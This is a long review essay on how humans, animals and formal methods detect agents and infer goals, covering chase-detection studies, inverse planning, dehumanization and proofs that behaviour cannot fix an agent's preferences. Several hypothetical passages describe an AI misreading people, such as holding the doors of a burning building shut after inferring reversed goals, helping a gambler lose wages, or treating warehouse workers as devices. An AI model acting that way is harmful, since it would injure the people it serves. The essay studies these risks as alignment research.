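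These viewers weren't simply mistaken, because Heider and Simmel had moved the cardboard shapes by hand to suggest a fight and a chase. They used words like "chases" in their own list of scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. This resembles Bennett's point that a mental description of an animal looking for food can capture what many different movements have in common.

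A person can have the concept of an agent and still not apply it to the moving shapes in the film. *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, by Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues, discusses a patient known as S.M., who had damage to almost all of her amygdala. This structure deep in the brain helps direct attention to socially important things. S.M. described the shapes almost entirely as inanimate objects. But when researchers asked questions that treated the shapes as people with personalities, she answered in those terms, and she had no trouble describing a dog as having a mind.

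S.M. was a single case, so Waytz and colleagues tested three women with damage mainly to one part of the amygdala. These women gave normal descriptions of films in which one triangle seems to trick or persuade another. They were less inclined than healthy people to attribute minds to inanimate things, but could do so when asked directly. The damage seems to leave the concept of a mind intact but affect when people use it. Similarly, an AI might discuss people as agents when asked but not think of them that way while working on something else.

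### How a pursuer can hide

Heider and Simmel's film changed many things at once, so it couldn't show exactly which motions matter. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl studied chasing with more control. Their displays contained several identical moving discs, and viewers had to say whether one (the "wolf") was pursuing another (the "sheep"). The researchers varied how directly the wolf headed for the sheep. At 0° the wolf always moved straight toward the sheep, while at 30° it could move in any direction up to 30° to either side of that line.

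Viewers easily found a wolf that moved straight toward its sheep, but did much worse as the maximum angle by which it could stray from that direction grew. The wolf still pursued effectively at angles where viewers struggled. If its headings are spread evenly over the permitted range, it approaches the sheep's current position at an average of sin θ/θ times its full speed, where θ is the maximum angle in radians. That is about 95% of full speed at 30° and 83% at 60°. In another version, people steered the sheep to try to escape the wolf. They did worst at intermediate angles, where the wolf moved directly enough to catch them but strayed too much for them to notice it.

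*Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD* replicated the strong effect of the angle and found that autistic people could also do the task. But people don't immediately notice even an obvious chase in a crowded display. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each additional object slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed a search for objects of the same color.

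The direction a shape faces also affects whether people see it as chasing something. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, people quickly spot a dart-shaped chaser if it points at its target, and do much worse if it doesn't. Darts that always point at a dot seem to be interacting with it even when they move at random. This cue suits animals, which usually face what they are chasing, but a drone can pursue someone while facing any direction. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that the placement of eyes on a shape made it seem more alive without making its chase easier to detect. So people may use partly different evidence to judge whether something is alive and what it is pursuing.

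### What infants expect

Babies seem to have expectations about goals before they can talk. In the best-known experiment, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle (*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, 1995). Then they removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so these infants apparently expected the circle to take the shortest available route. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way did not look longer at the jump.

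Liu and Spelke (2017) tested whether the result might mean only that infants expect things to move in straight lines when they can. In three experiments with 60 six-month-olds, they used curved paths and obstacles that the infants had not seen before. The infants still responded to whether an action was efficient, even when the agent had acted inefficiently earlier. This suggests that infants expect agents to limit their effort, whatever the shape of the easiest path.

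Infants could do this without any idea of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by the same research group as the barrier experiment, gives the example of the chicken that crosses the road. We can explain that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it crossed because it wanted to be on the other side. Only the second explanation mentions a mental state. The group argues that infants begin with the first kind, which needs only a goal, an action and the surroundings, and add beliefs and desires later. If so, an observer can predict much of what agents do before it attributes any mental states to them.

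*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) discusses a rival view, that infants first identify agents by cues in their motion. *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* reports that human newborns are sensitive to whether an object starts moving by itself, and that newly hatched chicks prefer shapes that do. The chicks had no experience of other animals, so the preference must have evolved. These findings are compatible with Gergely's, since an infant could use self-propelled motion to decide what to watch, and the efficiency of its movement to work out the agent's goal.

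### Planning run backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the expectation of efficiency into a mathematical model. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it cheaply. An observer sees the actions and has to work out the goal. The model does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

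The last term is the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The term before it is the probability that an agent with that goal would act in this way. Calculating it requires assuming that movement takes effort and that the agent usually takes the route requiring the least effort. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is minus the expected effort of reaching the goal starting with that action. The agent moves at random when β is zero and rarely makes a mistake when β is high.

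Suppose an agent walks around a wall with a gap that would be a shortcut to goal B but not to goal A. Both goals were equally likely at first, and agents go around 60% of the time when heading for A and 10% of the time when heading for B (these numbers are invented). The probability that the agent is heading for A is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Without the gap, agents heading for B would have to go around too, so the same walk would be much weaker evidence for A.

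In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The best version of the model allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved toward, reached 0.96. The gap widened slightly when another 16 people judged what a dot had been aiming for earlier in its path, with 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the simpler rule.

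The third experiment distinguished the two more clearly. Twenty-three people saw a dot reach its goal from several starting points and predicted its path from a new one. When the earlier paths all detoured through the same place, people expected the dot to go there again. A version of the model with intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for the simple rule. People may therefore need little more than a crude cue to interpret a simple action, but a model of planning helps explain how they predict behavior in new situations.

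*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, later used similar ideas to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) used them to model how people infer an agent's goals and actions from watching it move blocks. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the judgments of 60 people.

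The model's good fit to these judgments doesn't show that it can detect agents, because Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species and built the same assumption into the model. They propose deciding whether something is an agent by comparing how well goals explain its motion with how well the best explanation without goals does.

### Seeing agents that aren't there

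One popular hypothesis, called "hyperactive agency detection", holds that evolution made people too quick to see agents. *Religion and Morality* explains the reasoning. Mistaking the wind for a lion wastes a little energy, but missing a real lion can be fatal. If p is the probability of a lion, F the harm from fleeing for nothing and M the harm from ignoring a lion, fleeing is better whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%, so nearly all flights could be false alarms. Some researchers think that belief in gods and spirits is a by-product of such a bias.

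The calculation supports running away, but someone can run because they think there is a 2% chance of a lion, without falsely believing that one is there. The hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence that people see agents too often.

People do make such errors. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites an experiment in which people who had been led to expect letters or faces in pure visual noise reported seeing them over a third of the time. The link with religion is weaker. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes studies in which people with stronger supernatural beliefs were more biased toward seeing a human figure in a display. But in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, visitors to a paranormal fair classified unclear images as faces or houses, and believers showed no bias toward faces. Skeptics were biased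 toward houses and often mistook faces for them.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested 74 people with animations in which 12 moving dots either formed a walking person or were scrambled, among up to 192 distracting dots. With more distracting dots, people became more inclined to say that there was no walker, the opposite of what we would expect if people had a built-in bias toward seeing agents when the evidence is poor. Their expectations also affected their answers. People told that 75% of the animations contained a walker reported one more often than people told 25%, when the true figure was 50%, and the difference was greatest with the most distracting dots.

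Nobody in this experiment was in danger, so it can't rule out a bias that appears only when a missed agent could be dangerous. But it suggests that people's errors depend on what they expect to find, as Bayes' rule implies. A mind that thought agents were rare could make the opposite error and explain away weak evidence of them.

### Seeing people but not their minds

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people judge minds on two dimensions, experience and agency. More than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God, on 18 mental capacities. Experience, which includes the capacity to feel hunger, fear and pain, accounted for most of the variation. Agency covered capacities such as planning and self-control. People rated babies high on experience and low on agency, and God low on experience and high on agency. They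 were more reluctant to harm characters they rated high on experience, and thought characters high on agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong.

The methods for detecting agents in moving shapes mostly concern the second dimension. An observer that uses inverse planning can infer that someone is trying to reach a door without knowing whether being locked in would distress them. The survey measured what people believe about minds, so it can't show which beings feel anything. It suggests that human concern for others depends heavily on judging whether they can feel, and a system could predict behavior well without making that judgment.

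Brain imaging gives some evidence that people less readily see members of certain groups as agents. *The Brooms in Fantasia* (Harris and Fiske, 2008) discusses studies in which moving shapes activated a brain region that also helps people interpret others' intentions. In 2006, Harris and Fiske scanned students looking at photographs of people from different social groups. A region involved in thinking about other minds responded to most of the groups, but much less to homeless people and drug addicts. Their later work found more activity there when participants had to judge what food someone would like. The 2006 study was small, and weak activity in one region doesn't prove that the students saw these people as objects.

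Surveys show dehumanization more directly. In 2015, Nour Kteily and colleagues asked Americans to rate groups on a scale based on the familiar drawing of an ape becoming an upright human. Average ratings were above 90 out of 100 for Americans and in the high 70s for Muslims. The participants obviously knew that Muslims are human, but they could still rate them as less than fully human.

Critics of dehumanization theory, such as the psychologist Harriet Over, point out that hateful propaganda often calls its victims cunning or treacherous, words that only make sense for beings with minds. Alexander Landry and colleagues found a pattern in Nazi propaganda that may reconcile this objection with the theory. References to Jews' capacity to feel became less common in the years before the Holocaust, and references to their capacity to plan and intend became more common after it began. A person can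 therefore deny a group's feelings while regarding its members as capable and dangerous agents. An AI that modeled humans accurately as agents might also deny their feelings, and its accuracy about their agency would not correct that error.

### Cues that a different mind might share

Faces are probably the most parochial cue. They help humans find other animals because animals on Earth tend to have eyes and a mouth at the front, which an observer from elsewhere would have no reason to expect. Familiar speed is also a parochial cue. Waytz and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute mental states more readily to plants and other nonhuman things that move at a humanlike speed. Relying on its own familiar speed in the same way would mislead an observer that lived much faster or slower than we do.

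Self-propelled motion is less tied to human history, since any observer that understands energy could notice that some things move without a push. But cars and rockets do this too, and a person sitting still does not. The evidence that other species use motion cues is also less varied than it looks. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* reports that dogs distinguish shapes that chase each other from shapes that move independently, and Kawabe cites work in which lifelike motion triggered hunting in medaka fish. These animals are all vertebrates with a common ancestor, and they all had to find food or avoid predators. Attributing mental states to moving shapes may be rarer still. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* found no sign of it, although its films showed human behavior, such as mockery and seduction, that may mean nothing to a monkey.

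The best candidate for a shared cue is the efficient pursuit of a goal as obstacles change. William James described it in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn toward a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo finds a way over or around a wall to reach Juliet. Noticing this difference requires some ability to work out what the alternatives were and how much time or effort they would have taken, an ability that any mind that makes plans must have. It doesn't require a body like Romeo's or any experience of love.

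Efficiency alone doesn't distinguish agents from objects, because light also usually takes the quickest path between two points and changes its path when someone puts glass in the way. But an agent's path, unlike light's, depends on its information about what lies ahead. A man who hasn't heard that a bridge has collapsed will walk to the river, see the gap and turn back. To make sense of his route, an observer has to consider what he knew at the time as well as his goal.

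The observer also has to consider the right goals. In Baker and colleagues' simplest model, an agent has one fixed destination, so the model can explain any detour only as noise. Similarly, a mind that expected humans to seek only food, warmth and safety might see a woman go out of her way every Sunday to stand by a grave and conclude that she is a poor planner. If it allowed for goals it had not thought of, it could notice that she goes there from wherever she is and infer that she wants to visit the grave, even without knowing why.

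## Mathematical tests for whether a system is an agent

Baker and colleagues proposed detecting agents by comparing explanations of behavior that involve goals with explanations that don't. This only works if the observer has a list of goals an agent might have and a list of ways a thing without goals might behave. Computer scientists have since written such lists, and have also tried to define agency in terms of cause and effect. If one of these definitions worked for every observer, a mind that had never read any human writing could use it to detect people.

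### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing sets of predictions. In its test, a triangle moves one square at a time on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An observer watches the triangle and judges whether it is a "device", which only reacts to its surroundings, or an "agent", which is trying to reach a balloon.

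A device follows a rule that sets each move based only on what is in the square ahead and which way the device last moved. For example, one device goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns. There are about 280 trillion such rules, before allowing for random mistakes. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it, but sometimes makes mistakes.

The observer doesn't have to guess which device or which agent it is watching. It averages the predictions of all the devices, does the same for all the agents, and gives the two groups equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

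P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)]

Any particular path is very improbable, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
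| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the devices' score of 18.16 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 77 million, and the agents' score of 11.31 to about 1 in 82,000. The path was therefore about 944 times more probable if the triangle was an agent than if it was a device, and the probability that it was an agent is 944/945, or about 0.999. For the circling path, the same calculation gives a probability of less than one in a hundred million that the triangle was an agent, because an agent that wanted a balloon would not keep running in circles.

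Because the formula only compares devices with agents, it can give one a high probability even when neither explains the path well. On the random path, it gives the triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device. But an observer who expected each of the four moves equally often would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either group.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. Circling looks mindless because all four goals are balloons. A night watchman who walked the same round every hour would also look mindless to an observer who had never thought of guarding a building as a goal.

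In one case reported by Orseau and colleagues, allowing agents to change goals reversed the verdict. A triangle set off toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. Devices scored 64.49 and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, where a lower score means a better fit, so the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When the observer allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, they scored 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. People often change their goals, so an observer that didn't allow for this could watch a person cross a room and be almost certain that the person was a device.

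The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose the observer counts every possible computer program as a device and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs contain a planner, so the observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the description, that of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, which makes this redescription much less favorable. They accept that the answer will still reflect the observer's biases and background knowledge. They place a thermostat on the "knife edge" between agent and device, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

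### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

A path records only what a system did, and an object can do the right thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber could, but if the pipe were wider, a plumber would look for a bigger plug and the rock would do nothing different. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions in each situation, if it learned that its actions had different effects.

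The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30.

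An experimenter now changes how the world works and gives the mouse time to learn the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way more than half the time, it also starts going left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. The mouse adapts to both changes, so by this definition it is an agent.

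The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the position or the cheese for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. But it would still respond to changes in what gets it cheese, so its position was only a means to its goal, the cheese.

If a thermostat's heater were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making the room colder. It wouldn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished program usually doesn't,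 because its policy is frozen.

This definition handles the rock better than Orseau and colleagues' test would, but it is much harder to apply, because the observer has to change the world and make sure the system knows about the change. This is easy with humans, because the observer can tell them. An AI would not even need to experiment on people, because it could watch how they respond to changes in ordinary life. For example, when a shop closes, its customers read the notice on the door and go somewhere else.

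The method can still miscount agents. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that share a goal, which the robot learns by watching the human. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a fault to fix in later work, since the case breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions. It would be a serious fault for an AI trying to count people, because humans often share goals.

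### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The number is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The observer considers every level of competence the system might have at the goal, from hopeless to perfect, and uses the one that gives the best predictions.

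In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese is that the mouse will go toward it with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse actually does is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Systems that make more choices can score higher, since each choice adds evidence. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence.

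MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without going over a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the area that counted as success, the agent's score for that goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they had a program search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so the program could find a narrower goal that fitted its behavior better than its actual goal did. An observer might similarly conclude that a woman who always buys bread at the nearest bakery cares about that bakery in particular.

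The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring how directed a language model is toward the text it outputs. A system's score can also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed toward something that nobody thought to measure. They describe the score as evidence of goals, and warn that a system may have goals even when this evidence is missing.

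### The case that every test depends on the observer

Dennett's example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the center of the civilized world has a mathematical counterpart in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). The paper describes the mind of any system with inputs and outputs by inventing an environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The description is acceptable if, in the invented environment, the system's behavior would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

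They prove that every system has at least one acceptable description, though it may be trivial, such as one in which success is certain whatever the system does. They also prove that a system is deterministic if and only if some description makes its behavior the only best one. In one direction, the proof works by describing a deterministic system, which could be a falling stone, as believing that a single departure from its actual behavior would permanently end any chance of success. Under that description, its actual behavior is the only sensible one.

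McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests like Orseau and colleagues', because no behavior is unique to agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. But McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot yet tell a useful description from a useless one, and Dennett required the intentional stance to be useful. The beliefs attributed to the stone have to specify its entire path, so an observer who favors short descriptions would gain nothing by adopting them. The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal, but Orseau and colleagues accept only four.

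The most general argument comes from Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging each one:

1. An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing.
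2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not really act. To say where an action began, an observer needs a causal model, and someone has to choose the variables in it.
3. An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
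4. An agent adapts to what it experiences. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in its output counts, but doesn't if only a change in its rule counts.

These choices together make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one, though they give no formal proof and no rule for choosing a frame. Their examples show that frames can give different answers about some systems, which is weaker than showing that reasonable frames can give different answers about every system. Their claim that the choices are arbitrary is harder to accept, because an observer who has to choose a frame may still have good reasons for the choice. They mention one possible reason themselves, that some frames predict or explain more than others.

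In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize MacDermott and colleagues' measure using variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so moving at random does as well as any other strategy. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that in such cases nobody can tell random behavior from optimal pursuit of the goal.

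These cases are not strong objections to the measure. It gives a score of 0 whenever the system's choices make no difference to the goal, and 0 seems right for the stone. But the missing cheese does point to a gap, because the measure accounts for what a system can affect but not for what it believes. A man who goes out every evening to look for a lost dog, not knowing that it has died, would score 0 for the goal of finding it, since nothing he does can bring it home.

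Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would run the same way in each case. Further experiments could separate these three goals, but there are always finer distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what it thinks the first mouse thinks. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in a crowd of people, but a quantity can exist even if it is impractical to compute.

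One way to try to avoid these difficulties is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a network's weights do not directly encode its goals, but acknowledge that the kind of program they used may be at fault. The experiment used only two artificial tasks and very simple networks, so it is only weak evidence about whether better methods could find goals in a brain or a large AI system.

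### Attempts to find objective criteria

Several researchers have looked for a criterion for agency that depends on the system rather than the observer. To identify a system's boundaries, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) searches for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. A living body is such a pattern, but a soap bubble also qualifies.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use a system's internal workings to limit which beliefs and goals an observer can attribute to it. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) They interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs. When the system receives new information, its next state must match those beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and its action must be the best one given its beliefs and attributed goal. For example, a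 device that counts heads and tails can be interpreted as learning whether a coin is fair, but not if its counter is jammed. These conditions rule out many interpretations, but more than one can remain, and the attributed beliefs need not be true of the system's real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo therefore define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, which appeared online in January 2026, object that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of a perspective. They also distrust behavior as evidence, because circumstances can hide what a system is able to do, as when the best poker player at the table loses through bad luck. They sort systems by how they process information:

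- Class I systems simply react to what comes in, as in a simple reflex.
- Class II systems have some memory, but the rule by which they respond is fixed.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done and experienced.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Thermostats fail and human brains pass.

This may not remove the observer. If a system's rule changes in a regular way, an engineer can describe the changing part of the rule as part of the system's memory, and the enlarged system then follows a fixed rule. Whether the system belongs in Class II or Class III therefore seems to depend on what one calls memory and what one calls a rule. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptation. The idea that agency is a matter of perspective may be unwelcome, but that is not evidence against it.

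López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base their criterion for agency on how living things maintain themselves. They object that if an observer can call something an agent just by naming a state it tends toward, the concept will cover flames, hurricanes and thermostats as well as cells. A thermostat's standard of success comes from its designer and user, whereas a cell has its own standard, to continue, because it continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going. In their view, agency begins when such a system also anticipates what may happen and changes how it deals with its surroundings accordingly. They want researchers to test each of these conditions experimentally and to state the scale at which they apply it.

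These conditions are less arbitrary than goals chosen by an outsider, since anyone can check whether a cell repairs its membrane. But López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a part's causal role can change with the scale and with what one is trying to explain, so their conditions still depend on a frame, though an explicit one. Their account of agency would also exclude a chess computer, which Dennett's test includes. An AI that didn't repair or rebuild itself might have little use for a concept of agency that excluded it.

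### The comparison with velocity

Frame-dependence is not necessarily a defect. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Some facts, such as whether the train hits the buffers, are the same in both frames.

Some disagreements about agency are just as easy to convert. Suppose a second observer watches the triangle go straight to a balloon and uses Orseau and colleagues' lists, but believes that only one moving thing in a thousand is an agent. The path multiplies the odds by 944 for both observers. The original observer starts at even odds and ends at 944 to 1. The second starts at 1 to 999 and ends at 944 to 999, a probability of about 49%. Each can work out the other's answer, and more evidence of the same kind would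 bring their probabilities closer together.

Nobody has a similar formula for observers who draw different boundaries or consider different goals, and Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. Observers can still explain their frames to each other and run each other's experiments. Kenton and colleagues' mouse goes left when the cheese moves left, whatever anyone calls it, and an observer whose frame leaves this out will make worse predictions about the mouse. A mind that needs accurate predictions therefore has a reason to prefer some frames over others.

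The comparison with velocity fails when the observer has to act. A physicist who knows both of the passenger's speeds never has to decide which is the real one. But an AI that asked agents for permission and moved objects out of the way would have to choose how to treat each human it met. It might know that humans are agents in our frame and still act on a frame in which they are not.

### Whether reasonable frames disagree about humans

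The definitions give different results for thermostats. Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only in combination with the process that created it, and Kagan and colleagues don't count it as an agent. The results for humans don't differ in this way. Kenton and colleagues say that their method "reliably classifies humans as agents" and that the classification depends on how one applies the method only in borderline cases. Kagan and colleagues use the human brain as an example of a system clearly capable of agency.

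These conclusions about humans rest on argument, since the experiments involve triangles and simulated grids. But the argument is good. If the consequences of people's actions change and someone tells them so, they usually do something else. This is true of their work, their travel, their friendships and nearly everything else they do, so an observer would have plenty of evidence of it.

Some observers have good reasons to ignore much about the system they observe. Imagine an AI that manages a warehouse and knows its workers only through their handheld scanners. The scanner displays a shelf location, the worker goes there, and the scanner displays the next one. Given only this data, the simplest accurate description of the worker is a device that goes wherever the scanner directs it. That description is reasonable for moving boxes, but it omits the worker's reasons for being there, such as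 rent or a daughter's school fees, which nobody thought to measure. Kenton and colleagues note that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

So reasonable frames can give different answers about whether humans are agents when the observer sees only a narrow part of what they do. A more capable AI would be better at noticing what its frame leaves out, for example when half of a warehouse's workers stay away during a strike. But it would look for a better frame only if its current one predicted badly in ways that mattered to its goals, and a frame that ignores strikes may predict well enough because strikes are rare.

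### What behavior cannot settle about people's goals

An observer who knows that humans are agents still has to work out what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone can't reveal what agents want if they plan imperfectly, as humans do. People's behavior depends on both their goals and how they plan, and an observer sees only the behavior.

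A man might buy cigarettes every morning and tell his friends every evening that he wants to quit. He may want to quit but be weak in the mornings, or he may want to smoke and only say otherwise to please his friends. Asking him won't settle it, because his answer is one more piece of behavior to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help.

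They write the policy as π, the goal as a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value, and the planner as p. The planner turns a goal into a policy, so p(R) = π. For any goal whatever, there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Three explanations of this kind are especially simple:

- The person has no goals, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what π says, and does it.
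- The person wants, at each moment, to do anything except what π says, and always chooses what he wants least.

Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. An explanation's goal and planner together generate the policy with almost no extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three absurd explanations add only a few lines to the policy, so they are among the shortest possible. A sensible explanation also has to separate what people value from the many ways they fail to pursue it, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

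Even if an observer found the sensible explanation, simplicity would not distinguish it from its opposite. A reversed planner q treats every goal as p would treat its reverse, so q(R) = p(−R) and q(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who wants R and plans in the normal human way therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the reverse of R and plans backwards, and one description is only slightly longer than the other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't separate them either, because it gives the same score to a goal and its reverse. A mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the same score for being directed toward cheese as one that always runs to it.

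These errors could seriously harm the people concerned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if an assistant has no idea which goal is right, then whatever it does, its loss under some goal will be at least half the largest possible loss. An assistant that inferred the reverse of people's actual goals would predict as well as anyone that people will run out of a burning building. But it would conclude that they wanted to burn and were mistakenly acting against that goal, so it would hold the doors shut if it wanted to help them.

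The result has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't happen in any reasonable language, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. They also accept that an observer can learn what people want by using what they call normative assumptions, which concern goals or planning and can't be derived from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Most people who know the smoker would have an opinion about what he really wants, and many would agree.

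A language model could pick up these shared assumptions from human text, which is full of remarks about weakness of will, regret and self-deception. A mind that had learned only from physical measurements would need another source for them. The inverse planning model that fits people's judgments so well already includes one such assumption, that agents usually take the easiest route to what they want and that their mistakes are random.

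The assumption that mistakes are random works for dots in a maze but less well for people, who repeat the same mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes mislead any method that expects random ones. An AI using such a method would probably not get human goals backwards, but it could easily take people for better planners than they are. It might watch a gambler lose a week's wages every Friday, conclude that he enjoyed the casino more than anything else the money could buy, and help him get there.

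## Whether a mind that could predict humans physically would still see persons

An AI that misreads the gambler still treats him as someone who wants things. A much more capable AI might not need to consider his wants, if it could predict him from his atoms. Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians see Wall Street as a swarm of subatomic particles, and can predict days ahead the ink marks on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They never need the intentional stance. If that means that, from the Martians' point of view, nobody on Wall Street believes anything, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is.

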